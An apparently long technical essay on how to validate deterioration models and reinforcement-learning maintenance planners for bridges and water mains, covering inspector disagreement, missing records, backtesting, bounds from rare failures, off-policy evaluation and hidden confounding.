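Papakonstantinou, Guler and colleagues (2021), in *AI-enabled Fiscally Constrained Lifecycle Asset Management for Infrastructure Systems*, modeled how long a bridge deck stays at each condition rating and report that such methods can be highly accurate. The same document covers the ten-component DDMAC planner described earlier, but that planner takes its failure probabilities from a separate table. Accurate predictions of deck ratings therefore can't confirm those probabilities.

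A simulator of this kind calculates the chance of failure in two parts:

P(failure) = Σ P(failure | condition) · P(condition)

Past inspection ratings can test a model's predictions of bridge condition, but only failure records can test the probability it assigns to failure in a given condition. Suppose two simulators predict identical deterioration, but one gives a bridge in the worst condition a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and the other gives it 1 in 100. Both fit the past ratings equally well. If a failure costs ten times as much as rebuilding, as the Virginia study assumed, the expected loss from leaving that bridge for another year is 1 percent of the rebuilding cost in the first simulator and 10 percent in the second. A planner could reasonably postpone rebuilding under the first simulator and rebuild immediately under the second.

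The effect of a repair is even harder to test, because it is the difference between what happened to the asset and what would have happened without the work. Comparing ratings before and after a repair can show an improvement that the repair didn't cause. For example, a group of elements might all have a true rating of 5 but be inspected with a typical error of one point. If crews repair every element rated 4 or lower, the repaired elements will have had an average rating of about 3.8. Even if the repairs have no effect, their next ratings will average 5, so the work will seem to have added 1.2 points.

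Comparing repaired assets with unrepaired ones doesn't solve this, since crews choose the assets they repair for a reason. (The same difficulty arises in estimating a new policy's value from old decisions.)

### How much inspectors disagree

The one-point error in that example is realistic. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (Moore, Phares, Graybeal et al., 2001) reports on US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tests of 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies at seven bridges. Using the same instructions and tools, the inspectors carried out six routine inspections, in which they rated the deck, the structure supporting it and the foundations from 0 to 9. They also did two in-depth inspections for specific defects and two tasks that followed their own states' procedures.

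On average, each part of a bridge received between four and five different ratings, and the maximum was six. FHWA estimates that 68 percent of ratings fall within one point of the average for that part, and 95 percent within two. On the US scale 5 is fair and 4 is poor, so a single point can change a bridge's category. Having an engineer's licence or experience in bridge inspection made little difference to the ratings inspectors gave.

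Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating good components too low and bad ones too high, and many of their ratings fell between 5 and 7. A model fitted to such ratings will probably understate how many assets are in bad condition.

Small defects were much harder to find. In more than 300 checks of welds with signs of cracking, inspectors correctly identified the signs in 12, or 3.9 percent. They found loose or faulty bolts about a quarter of the time. About 19 percent of one concrete deck had delaminated (split into layers under the surface), but only 5 of 22 teams came within five percentage points of that figure. The researchers had told the teams not to mark the deck, which may have made this task harder than usual.

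Disagreement on this scale can make stable assets appear to deteriorate. Suppose two inspectors independently rate a component whose true rating stays at 6, and their errors are of the size FHWA found. They would agree only about 27 percent of the time. The second rating would be lower about 36 percent of the time and higher just as often. If an analyst then deleted the increases, assuming they were unrecorded repairs, 57 percent of the remaining pairs would show a decline that never happened. Inspectors who have the previous report will probably disagree with it less, but a repeated rating is then weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

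A POMDP can allow for these errors if somebody estimates how likely each rating is in each true condition. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trained a planner for three bridges and assumed that ratings match true condition, because data on inspectors' precision are rarely available. This assumption is understandable in a demonstration, which also used invented deterioration rates. An agency that plans to act on a planner's output could collect such data by repeating FHWA's experiment on a small scale, sending several teams to rate the same twenty or thirty bridges.

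### Repairs and failures missing from the records

Unrecorded repairs make assets seem to last longer. Suppose 10 of every 100 elements in good condition decline each year, but crews patch 4 of them before the next inspection and nobody logs the work. Inspectors then record only 6 declines, and a model fitted to their records will predict that elements stay in good condition for about 17 years on average instead of 10.

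Even well-run utilities have this gap. *Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction* (Laven, 2024) covers 153,868 breaks across about 582,000 pipe segments from six utilities in Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. Two of them, American Water and Peel Region in Ontario, did not track which pipes they had rehabilitated.

Assets that failed and were removed before the records began are missing from the data. *Customised-sampling approach for pipe failure prediction in water distribution networks* covers a UK network of more than 937,000 pipes, over a quarter of them between 50 and 100 years old, with failure data for 2019 and 2020 only. If crews dug up a 1930 main in 1985 after repeated bursts, neither the main nor its bursts would appear in such data, which would include only the 1930 mains still in use when the records began.

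Pipes taken out of service before record-keeping began are missing from the failure data, a problem statisticians call left truncation. The usual correction counts each pipe only at the ages when its failures were being recorded. If the records cover only 2019 and 2020, a main laid in 1930 contributes data for ages 89 and 90. This gives a fair break rate for old pipes still in use, but it can't show what happened to the pipes that were already gone.

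Records may assign a failure to the pipe that replaced the failed one. Laven found 17 breaks at American Water where the repair crew had measured a steel pipe but the database listed another material. Most of these breaks were older than the pipe they were assigned to, so they had probably happened on steel mains that the utility later replaced. Reassigning 15 of the breaks would raise the break rate for the smallest steel mains sixfold, from 7.3 to 43.8 per 100 kilometres a year. Records can also put failures in the wrong place. In Amsterdam, the software that converted addresses into map positions couldn't locate houseboats, so it assigned 26 of their leaks to the lowest house number on the street, where the nearest pipe was a large concrete main.

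Early replacement leaves a different gap in the data, called right censoring. For example, say four of ten identical mains break for the first time at age 40, and the utility replaces the other six at age 60, before they break, because it is repaving the street. An analyst would get a typical life of 40 years from the broken mains alone, or 52 years by treating the replacements as failures. Both figures are too low because the six replaced mains would have lasted more than 60 years, though nobody knows how much more. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for such data, counts only the four breaks as failures but includes the service time of all ten mains, which is 520 pipe-years. If the break rate is constant, that is one failure every 130 pipe-years.

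Scoring a model's forecasts needs a similar correction. *Predictive Analytics for Water Asset Management* (2020) gives extra weight to pipes with known outcomes, to represent similar pipes that dropped out of the records. Its survival model had an average squared error of about 0.016 over a 100-year prediction window. This low error may not show skill, because if 1.6 percent of pipes fail, a forecast that every pipe will certainly survive also scores 0.016. The window is also much longer than most break records, which run from 13 to 56 years at Laven's six utilities.

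These corrections usually assume that pipes leave the records for reasons unrelated to their condition, but utilities try to replace the worst ones first. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 mains, 200 are weak and have a 10 percent chance of breaking each year, while 800 are sound and have a 1 percent chance, so the overall rate is 2.8 percent. Over the next decade, the utility replaces 150 of the weak mains. If the remaining old mains have not changed, their break rate is 1.5 percent. Even if ageing has made each of them 25 percent more likely to break, the rate is only 1.9 percent, so the old mains appear to have improved.

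Selective replacement may partly explain a strange result in Laven's data, where break rates peak when pipes are about 40 to 45 years old and then fall until about age 100. Laven suspects a physical cause, partly because the pattern also appears when the same groups of pipes in Toronto and Peel are followed for decades. But removing the weak pipes first could produce the same curve within a single group. A simulator fitted directly to the curve would predict fewer breaks for a main at age 90 than at 45.

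### A fair backtest

The best use of imperfect records is a backtest. The agency picks a cut-off year, say 2018, fits the model to earlier data, freezes it, and compares its predictions with what happened afterwards. The model should receive only the information the agency had in 2018. It should use the 2018 list of assets, because today's list shows new pipes where old ones have since broken. Choices about data cleaning and model type are also part of the fitting, so nobody should revise them after seeing the later years.

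Calibration and ranking need separate scores. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed break rates, for example if about 20 of every 1,000 pipes with a predicted risk of 2 percent break. It ranks well if the pipes that break had higher predicted risks than the others. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pipe that broke had a higher predicted risk than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged but halves the expected cost of waiting, so a planner would postpone too much work.

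Overall accuracy does not show whether a model can predict breaks. Only 0.9 percent of the yearly records in Laven's data contain a break, so a forecast that pipes never break would be 99.1 percent accurate. *Novel Sewer Defect Prediction Leveraging Advanced Machine Learning (ML) Models* describes the same problem in sewers, where an earlier model scored well overall on data in which most pipes were in good condition.

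Evaluators should calculate both scores separately by material, age and district, because errors can cancel in the total. A model could predict too many breaks in plastic pipe and too few in cast iron and still get the citywide number right. Comparisons for small groups should allow for chance. If a model predicts 10 breaks in a district and 15 occur, that is weak evidence against it, since chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8 percent of the time, but if it predicts 100 and 150 occur, the model is wrong.

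Hard drives fail quickly and in large numbers, so they show what a thorough backtest looks like. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) fitted models to data up to the end of each year from 2017 to 2025 and predicted failures in the following year (for 2026, only the first half). The nine tests covered 24,975 failures. The paper acknowledges that it also used those years to choose between models, so the tests are weaker than one on data that played no part in that choice. It also says that checking the intervals around nine yearly totals can't establish calibration. If intervals labelled 95 percent actually contain the outcome only 80 percent of the time, all nine totals will still fall inside them about 13 percent of the time, assuming the years are independent.

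A public agency could avoid the first problem by giving its latest two or three years of records to someone outside the modelling team, who would release them only for the final test.

### Results for water mains

Validation against past failures and inspections is not yet routine. Vishwakarma (2025), in *Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems*, reviewed methods for choosing which pipes to renew and found that real-world validation was limited and often only internal. In retrospective tests at several US utilities, Vishwakarma's own models were more accurate and better calibrated than age-based rankings and rules of thumb.

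In Laven's results, the design of the test slightly affected the best model's score. Its AUC was 0.904 when training and test records came from the same years, 2010 to 2014, and 0.892 when it trained on 2010 to 2012 and predicted 2013 and 2014. The difference suggests that mixing the years let some information from later years leak into training. In the stricter test, the 10 percent of pipe segments the model ranked riskiest still accounted for about 63 percent of the breaks.

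That is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that replacing a tenth of the network would prevent 63 percent of breaks. Long segments break more often because they contain more pipe, and they cost more to replace. In Laven's final model, which predicts breaks over five years, the riskiest tenth among segments of similar length accounted for only about 38 percent of breaks. The number of breaks prevented also depends on how well the new pipes perform, which a test of failure predictions doesn't measure.

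For each utility, Laven trained the final model on data from the other five and tested it on later years. Its ranking was much better for some groups of pipes than for others:

| Pipes grouped by | Highest AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Waternet, Amsterdam: 0.88 | Toronto and Singapore: 0.80 |
| Material | PVC: 0.91 | Asbestos cement: 0.69 |
| Age | 8 to 12 years: 0.90 | Over 58 years: 0.77 |
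| Past rehabilitation | None: 0.87 | Some: 0.73 |
| Breaks in the previous five years | None: 0.84 | At least one: 0.61 |

Some of this is unavoidable, because pipes in a narrow group are similar and so harder to rank. But the model does worst on pipes that are old, have been rehabilitated or have broken recently, which a planner's overall AUC would not show. Those are the pipes a utility argues about when it sets its renewal budget.

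Laven tested calibration by grouping pipes by utility, material and diameter, then comparing predicted and actual breaks over five years. The average error was 18 breaks per group, against 26 for a simple forecast that each group would have as many breaks as in the previous five years. This comparison is essential because even the simple forecast explained 97 percent of the variation between groups, close to the model's 99 percent. Laven also reports a calibration error of exactly zero for individual risks, but this has no value as a test because the method adjusted the risks using the same bins that it later used to score them.

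Laven left out groups with fewer than one failure a year because they were too small for this comparison. Large mains can easily fall into such groups. In Laven's data, mains of at least 900 millimetres had no more than 0.74 breaks per 100 kilometres a year, compared with 116.5 for pipes under 100 millimetres. A burst in a large main can cut off far more customers, so the model's predictions may be least tested for some of the most expensive failures.

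### When almost nothing fails

Bridge collapses take this problem to its extreme. Suppose that an agency has run 2,000 bridges for ten years without a collapse, which gives it 20,000 failure-free bridge-years. If the yearly chance of collapse is p, the chance of seeing none in n bridge-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

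e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

After 20,000 bridge-years without a collapse, the upper bound on the collapse rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000 a year. Across 2,000 bridges, a rate that high would mean a collapse about every three years. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, the agency would need about 300,000 bridge-years without a collapse, which would take its 2,000 bridges 150 years. If one bridge collapsed during that time, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 bridge-years.

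The record is also of limited use for choosing between simulators. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of ten years without a failure is 82 percent. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is still 14 percent. An agency that was undecided between the two rates would then lean towards the lower one, but a simulator with ten times the risk would remain plausible.

The bound is weaker for bridges in poor condition, which matter most to a planner. If only 4 percent of the 20,000 bridge-years involved such bridges, there are only 800 bridge-years of evidence about them, and the bound rises to about 1 in 270. The record of no failures was also collected under the old policy, when engineers may have repaired or closed poor bridges quickly. It therefore doesn't show how often poor bridges would fail if a planner left them in service longer.

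The formula assumes independent bridge-years with a constant risk. One flood can damage many bridges at once, so 20,000 bridge-years in a single river basin may provide much less information than 20,000 independent bridge-years.

### Getting more out of few failures

Agencies can get more data by pooling their records. Fifteen agencies with 2,000 bridges each would collect 300,000 bridge-years in a decade. If no bridges collapsed, those records could support an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the annual collapse rate, but only for the average across all fifteen agencies. The average would also be 1 in 100,000 if one agency had a rate of 15 in 100,000 and the other fourteen had no risk. Pooling therefore helps most when the agencies' bridges, climates and maintenance are similar.

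When Laven trained a water-main model on data from all six utilities together, the 10 percent of segments ranked riskiest accounted for about 56 percent of later breaks, compared with 50 percent when each utility used only its own data. But the utilities counted breaks differently. Waternet's break rate for some pipe materials was more than three times that of the next highest utility, which Laven attributes to Waternet's records including repairs to valves and water meters and even leaks inside customers' properties. Agencies need to agree on what counts as a failure before they pool their records.

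Near-failures, such as emergency closures or serious cracks found in time, are more common than collapses. To use them, an analyst has to estimate how many would have ended in collapse if nobody had stepped in. Suppose an agency had 60 emergency closures in 20,000 bridge-years. If 1 in 100 of those bridges would otherwise have collapsed, the risk of collapse without intervention is 3 in 100,000 a year. If 1 in 10 would have, it is 3 in 10,000. A tenfold uncertainty in that share therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty in the risk. A planner that inspects less often will also find fewer near-failures, which could look like an improvement in safety.

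Physical models calculate the stress on a pipe or beam and how much load it can still bear, so they can estimate the risk of a failure that has never occurred. *Integrating machine learning and multi-criteria decision analysis for health risk management* notes that, for water pipes, these models need a lot of costly inspection data. They also cover only the kinds of failure that their builders included. Their great advantage is that engineers can check the intermediate steps. When a crew replaces an unbroken main, it can measure how much of the pipe wall is left and compare that with the prediction. Digging provided a similar check in Flint, Michigan, where it tested a model's guesses about lead pipes. Each early replacement would then provide some evidence about the pipe, even though nobody will observe the age at which it would have failed.

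### The Silver Bridge and what a rating leaves out

The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people. *Studying the Reliability of Bridge Inspection* (Phares, Rolander and colleagues, 2000) attributes the collapse to the fracture of a single eyebar, a steel bar with a hole at the end for a connecting pin. The disaster led to the national inspection programme, whose standards took effect in 1971. The bridge had no national rating, so its collapse can't show that the present system would have missed the danger.

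FHWA's later trial suggests that it might have. A condition rating sums up a whole component in one number, and one cracked bar among many sound ones may not change that number much. The inspectors in the trial missed nearly all the weld cracks, even during in-depth inspections. Fewer than half recognised that one of the test bridges was fracture-critical, meaning that the loss of a single part could bring it down. Gross also lists internal corrosion and scour, the washing away of the riverbed around a foundation, as problems that are hard to detect in routine inspections. A bridge with any of these faults can hold a fair rating for years, and a planner that takes its failure probabilities from ratings alone would have no basis for moving it up the list.

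## Can past decisions show how a new policy would have performed?

A backtest can check a forecast, because the records eventually show whether each pipe broke, but checking a decision is harder. If a utility patched a water main in 2012 and the planner would have replaced it, the utility now has 14 years of data on the patched main and none on how a new main would have performed in its place.

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate how a new one would have performed. In maintenance, the old policy is whatever the agency's engineers did. The methods depend on the engineers having sometimes made the choice the planner would have made.

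### Reweighting the histories that match

The simplest method, importance sampling, keeps the histories that match the new policy and gives them extra weight to stand in for the rest. If engineers made the planner's choice for one in four similar assets, each matching asset counts four times. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, give the estimator for a series of decisions, which in maintenance terms is

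V = (1/n) · Σᵢ ρ(i) · G(i), where ρ(i) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here n is the number of assets and G(i) is the total cost of asset i over the period. For each year t, π is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action, and μ is the probability that the old policy took it. If a planner always chooses the same action in the same situation, π is 1 when that action matches the recorded one and 0 when it doesn't, so a single mismatch removes the asset's whole history from the estimate.

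The estimate of the new policy's performance is right on average if three conditions hold. The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one would take, which statisticians call overlap. The analyst must know the probability with which the old policy chose each action. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the engineers' choice and the outcome.

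Suppose an agency has 20 years of records on 1,000 similar assets, and each year its managers made the planner's choice with probability 0.8, independently of other years. The chance that an asset's record matches the planner's choices in all 20 years is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. About 12 of the 1,000 assets would remain in the estimate, each with a weight of about 87.

If 5 percent of assets would fail within 20 years under the planner, there is a 56 percent chance that no matching asset failed, which would make the estimated failure rate zero. One failure would give an estimate of 8.7 percent, and two would give 17.3 percent. The estimate can't be near 5 percent, although its average over many such datasets would be correct.

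| Yearly chance of the planner's choice | Matching after 5 years (weight) | Matching after 20 years (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 328 of 1,000 (3.1) | 12 of 1,000 (87) |
| 0.95 | 774 of 1,000 (1.3) | 358 of 1,000 (2.8) |

A five-year window leaves far more data but omits most of the costs a maintenance policy is meant to control. If costs are the same every year and the discount factor is 0.97, the first five years account for only 31 percent of the discounted cost of a 20-year plan. A short window therefore favours postponing renewals, just as a short planning horizon does. An end-of-plan charge like the one in the Virginia study would help, but calculating it requires a deterioration model. Splitting the records into four five-year windows doesn't solve the problem, because the later windows start with the assets in the condition the old policy left them in.

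An agency can also get more data by evaluating a smaller change, as the second row of the table shows. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes itself as part of recent research that reduces random error by studying policies close to current practice. An agency's estimate of the effect of resurfacing roads slightly earlier would be much more reliable than its estimate of the effect of handing the whole programme to a planner.

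High agreement can also be misleading. If the engineers and the planner each renew 1 percent of mains a year and never choose the same ones, they still agree about 98 percent of the mains, because both leave nearly all of them alone. Yet the records contain none of the renewals the planner would have made.

Fixed rules cause a similar problem. If a utility always replaces a main after its third break, reweighting its records cannot show what happens to mains left in the ground after that. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) notes that governments and health systems rarely randomise their decisions explicitly. Analysts therefore have to estimate the old probabilities from the records, as *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) explains. Small errors multiply over the years. If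 the true probability of each year's decision is 0.80 and the analyst estimates 0.85, the 20-year weight is 26 instead of 87.

Poor overlap can make a dangerous policy look good. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives an example from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critical patients, so a policy of never treating them matches almost none of the histories that ended in death. The estimate therefore leaves out those deaths, and the policy scores well. In the same way, a planner that never repaired bridges in poor condition would mostly match the histories of bridges that never reached that condition.

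### Estimating the value of each choice

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matching histories. It works backwards from the last year, using regression to estimate the value of taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards:

Q(t)(s, a) ≈ average of [ r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(t+1)(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation again, but it uses the new policy's choices instead of the best ones and averages over recorded cases of action a in state s instead of using known transition probabilities. The analyst can therefore learn what patching does at age 30 from one pipe's record and what happens to patched pipes at age 40 from another's. In the example above, the analyst can use all 20,000 asset-years, about 16,000 of which record the action the planner would choose, instead of 12 complete histories.

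Fitted Q-evaluation still needs overlap and a recorded state that includes the engineers' reasons. It also needs that state to be Markov and a regression flexible enough to represent the true values. Yin and colleagues show that the squared error of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of years, while that of fitted Q-evaluation grows with the square of the number of years when states and actions are few enough to list in a table. If the regression has the wrong form, however, it adds an error that more data won't remove.

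In the tabular case, fitted Q-evaluation amounts to estimating transition probabilities from the records and then running the new policy in the resulting model. An agency that uses it has therefore built another simulator, and gaps in the records make that simulator less reliable.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the fitted values and uses importance weights to correct them:

V = (1/n) · Σᵢ { V̂(s₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · ρ(1:t) · [ rₜ + γ · V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ] }

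The hats mark fitted values, V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's choices, and ρ(1:t) is the product of the ratios up to year t. The square bracket is the difference between each year's result and the fitted prediction. For a single decision, suppose the fitted model predicts an average cost of 10 under the planner. If, after weighting, assets that received the planner's choice cost 1 more than predicted, the corrected estimate is 11.

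With enough data, a doubly robust estimate is right if either the old policy's probabilities or the fitted values are right. It still requires overlap between the old and new policies and a record of the reasons for past decisions. Over 20 years, the corrections for the last years again come from about 12 assets with weights near 87, and Yin and colleagues list this method's error as exponential in the horizon too. Clinical researchers use it nonetheless. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, uses fitted Q-evaluation to compute doubly robust scores.

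Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, advises treating agreement among the three methods only as a diagnostic, because they share assumptions and can all be wrong together.

### Reasons that engineers never wrote down

The most damaging shared assumption is that the records include the engineers' reasons for their decisions. An unrecorded reason that affects both the decision and the outcome is a confounder.

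Suppose 1,000 bridge decks have the same recorded rating. Engineers on site notice fine cracks in 200 of them but don't log the cracks. They repair 80 percent of the cracked decks and 10 percent of the others. Repair cuts the chance of a deck deteriorating to poor condition within five years from 50 to 20 percent for cracked decks, and from 5 to 2 percent for the others.

| | Repaired | Left alone |
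|---|---|---|
| Cracked decks | 160 | 40 |
| Other decks | 80 | 720 |
| Share that became poor | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| Share if all 1,000 had been treated this way | 5.6% | 14.0% |

An analyst who sees only the ratings and repairs would conclude that repair nearly doubles the risk. All three estimators would reproduce this error and give a higher score to a planner that repairs fewer decks. Records on a million decks would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct the error.

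The bias can also favor repair. If engineers skip decks they consider too damaged to patch, the repaired decks start out healthier, and repair looks more effective in the records than it is. An agency therefore has to find out what information its engineers used when deciding on each type of work.

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded reason would have to be to change the conclusion. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, uses a limit called Γ (gamma) on how far a hidden factor u can shift the odds of an action:

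1/Γ ≤ odds(action | recorded state, u) / odds(action | recorded state) ≤ Γ

Hidden factors have no influence when Γ is 1, and can at most double or halve the odds that an asset receives the action when Γ is 2. If a share p of the assets received the action, the correct weight for each of those assets lies between p + (1 − p)/Γ and p + Γ(1 − p), and the weights average 1. The worst case gives the decks that became poor the most weight these limits allow, and the best case gives them the least.

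In the bridge example, engineers repaired 24 percent of the decks. At Γ = 2, the share of decks becoming poor could be from 8.7 to 24.6 percent if all were repaired and from 6.5 to 9.1 percent if none were. These ranges overlap, so the claim that repair is harmful no longer holds. It fails once Γ reaches about 1.9.

The cracks in this example have a much stronger influence than that, raising the odds of repair from 24:76 to 80:20, a Γ of about 12.7. At that level, the ranges are 4 to 74 percent with repair and 6 to 28 percent without. Both contain the true answers but are too wide to guide a decision. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting more data when the range is this wide.

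The records can't be used to estimate Γ, the limit on how much an unrecorded reason could change the odds of repair. A reasonable starting point is to measure how much a recorded reason, such as a logged leak, changes those odds, and then ask engineers whether anything missing from the records matters as much. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result for a given Γ. The resulting policy is cautious, but its guarantee holds only if the effect of unrecorded reasons stays within that limit.

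Repeated decisions make the bounds much wider. Suppose 76 percent of assets go without repair each year. At Γ = 2, the correct weight for one year without repair lies between 0.88 and 1.24. Multiplying these limits over 20 years gives a range from 0.08 to 74. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) obtained informative bounds in simulated medical cases where hidden factors mainly affected a single decision. That condition seldom holds for an asset that engineers visit for decades.

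How long the hidden factor lasts also matters. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) derived bounds for endless sequences of decisions. Bruns-Smith explains that these bounds can stay tight because they assume the hidden factor doesn't carry over from one decision to the next, such as whether a contractor happens to be free that year. When a factor persists, the existing bounds become extremely conservative. Corrosive soil and bad workmanship both persist, and utilities often have no record of either.

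### False gains in hospital records

Medicine has tried these methods for longer and has also had misleading results. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with simulated sepsis patients. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the learning program, then used the simulator to calculate how the learned policy would have performed. Off-policy estimates of its performance, including one from a fitted model, were too high.

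*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing a false gain can look. The study evaluated learned policies for prescribing clot-preventing drugs to 44,894 stroke patients in Korea. Each history had only two decisions, yet importance sampling had an effective sample size of 0.21 percent, or about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation instead. The learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors on one version of the score, on a scale where the full range of disability is about 1. This result had a p-value of 0.0002 and passed a standard check for hidden confounders.

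The outcome score was the problem because disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and sicker patients also received different treatment. Rhee subtracted the disability predicted from each patient's condition at admission and scored the policies again. The gain fell by three-quarters to 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.29. Rhee estimates that the subtraction could also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, so a small benefit remains possible. This is a single preprint from a company laboratory covering one country's registry, but its test is easy to copy.

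A maintenance planner could produce the same illusion. If it is scored on each asset's final condition, assets that start in good condition will score well under almost any policy. Analysts can predict each asset's final rating from its starting rating, age and material, subtract that prediction from the actual rating, and check whether the planner still has an advantage.

### One budget makes one history

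Assets that share a budget don't have independent histories, although the analysis so far has treated them that way. Whether the planner would have renewed a particular main in 2018 depends on the condition of every other main that year and on the money left. Both would have been different if the planner had also made the choices from 2015 to 2017. The analyst therefore can't be sure what the planner would have done with that main, or what would have followed.

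Treating the whole network as one asset means using only the years in which the entire programme matched the new policy's choices. Such years become rarer as the network grows. If each asset matches independently with probability 0.8, a programme for ten assets matches 11 percent of the time, and one for 1,000 assets matches with a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁷.

Mate and colleagues reach the same conclusion for health programmes that allocate a limited number of home visits. Even a randomised trial gives only one independent sample of how an allocation policy performs on a group, whatever the group's size. They find that weighting by probabilities fails entirely over several rounds, because nobody observed the states that the other people would have been in. By this reasoning, 30 years of records on 50,000 pipes give a city only one independent sample, which is the history of the whole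 network.

Newer methods can include a budget, but the limit they enforce is weaker than a public agency needs. *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) tested policies for a Colombian cash-transfer programme under four budgets, accounting for the effect one person's treatment can have on another's outcome. All the policies met the limit in every test on held-out data, but the limit applied to *expected* spending, so the guarantee is no stronger than the one a Lagrange multiplier provides.

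Off-policy evaluation is better suited to narrow questions about individual assets, such as whether sealing a road a year earlier slows its decline. Adding up the answers gives a network total only if a separate calculation shows that the agency could have afforded all the work.

### What researchers have tested on pipes and bridges

Offline reinforcement learning learns the policy itself from past records, without trial and error. The main danger is that the program will overrate actions that rarely appear in the records, because the records have no bad results to correct its estimates. Conservative Q-learning counters this by lowering the estimated value of such actions. Zhao points out, in the context of medicine, that this makes the learning more cautious but can't remove confounding from the records.

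In *A maintenance planning framework using online and offline deep reinforcement learning*, Bukhsh, Molegraaf and Jansen (2023) applied conservative Q-learning to simulated maintenance records for water pipes. They first trained an ordinary deep Q-learning planner on 16 pipes with real ages, lengths and materials, and saved 1,000 simulated 100-year histories from its training. The conservative planner then learned from those histories alone. It had the lowest average cost of the methods compared and made 89 replacements, compared with the first planner's 122, but the first planner had a lower failure probability.

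Both scores come from the same simulator, which treats every pipe as independent and has no shared budget. The 89 replacements amount to one per pipe every 18 years, far more often than utilities replace real mains. The study therefore shows that conservative Q-learning can produce a good policy from a suitable dataset, but not whether a utility's records are suitable.

A side result from Bukhsh and colleagues suggests that past decisions may not show how a new policy would have performed. When they replaced the training histories with histories from the finished expert planner, the conservative planner learned poorly, which they attribute to the narrow range of actions in the expert's data. Random decisions worked about as well as the original training histories, given longer training. A competent utility's records probably resemble the expert's, because its engineers don't replace sound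 pipes at random. Such consistent decisions leave little overlap with any other policy.

In *Universal decision-making system for life cycle maintenance of bridge*, Chen, Chai and Li used records of 1,426 US bridges. They counted how often bridges moved between good, fair and poor condition from 2016 to 2021 under each type of recorded work, and turned the counts into transition probabilities. They then trained a deep Q-learning planner in a model built from those probabilities. In 100 simulated 30-year runs, the planner beat an expected total reward 98 times. The runs used the same fitted model, so the score does not show how the planner's decisions would have worked on real bridges.

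The fitted probabilities are also odd, because a good bridge has an 8 percent chance of being poor after "replacement" and no chance if left alone. Agencies may have replaced some bridges because their engineers knew of faults that the ratings missed. The data could also contain errors, or the work codes might describe proposed jobs instead of finished ones. Chen and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and a planner trained on these numbers would learn that replacing a good bridge makes it more likely to be poor.

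The planner's value estimates also need checking. Under the study's rewards and probabilities, leaving a good bridge alone for 30 years should be worth about 42 points. The trained network assigns that choice a value of 3.1, so either the published table has mislabelled rows or the training went wrong. A simple hand calculation reveals this discrepancy, but the 98 percent success rate does not.

Agencies can make their future records more useful with little extra work. When engineers decide on a job, they could log the alternatives they considered, what they saw on site and how close the decision was. Analysts could then adjust for conditions, such as cracks, that would otherwise be hidden confounders, and use the close decisions to find where overlap exists. If an agency also chose at random in some of the closest cases, it would know the exact probability of each choice and would have begun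 a small field trial.

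## How much does a plan suffer when the model is wrong?

Even with good records, a deterioration model will have some error. Part of that error is harmless, because the planner would choose the same work if it had the correct numbers. The rest causes the planner to spend money on the wrong assets, and this can go on for years before anyone notices.

### When an error changes the decision

Suppose that renewing a certain water main costs 100 units. Deferring the job for a year saves 5 units, but a failure in the meantime would cost 1,000. If p is the chance of a failure that the renewal would have prevented, the expected gain from deferring is

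gain = 5 − 1,000 · p

so deferral pays only if p is below 0.5 percent. If the model gives 0.3 percent, the planner expects to gain 2 units and defers the job. If the true figure is 0.8 percent, each deferral loses 3 units in expectation. A utility that defers 200 such mains loses 600 units a year, enough to renew six of them. It could easily miss the problem, because even at 0.8 percent there is a 20 percent chance that none of the 200 mains fails in a given year.

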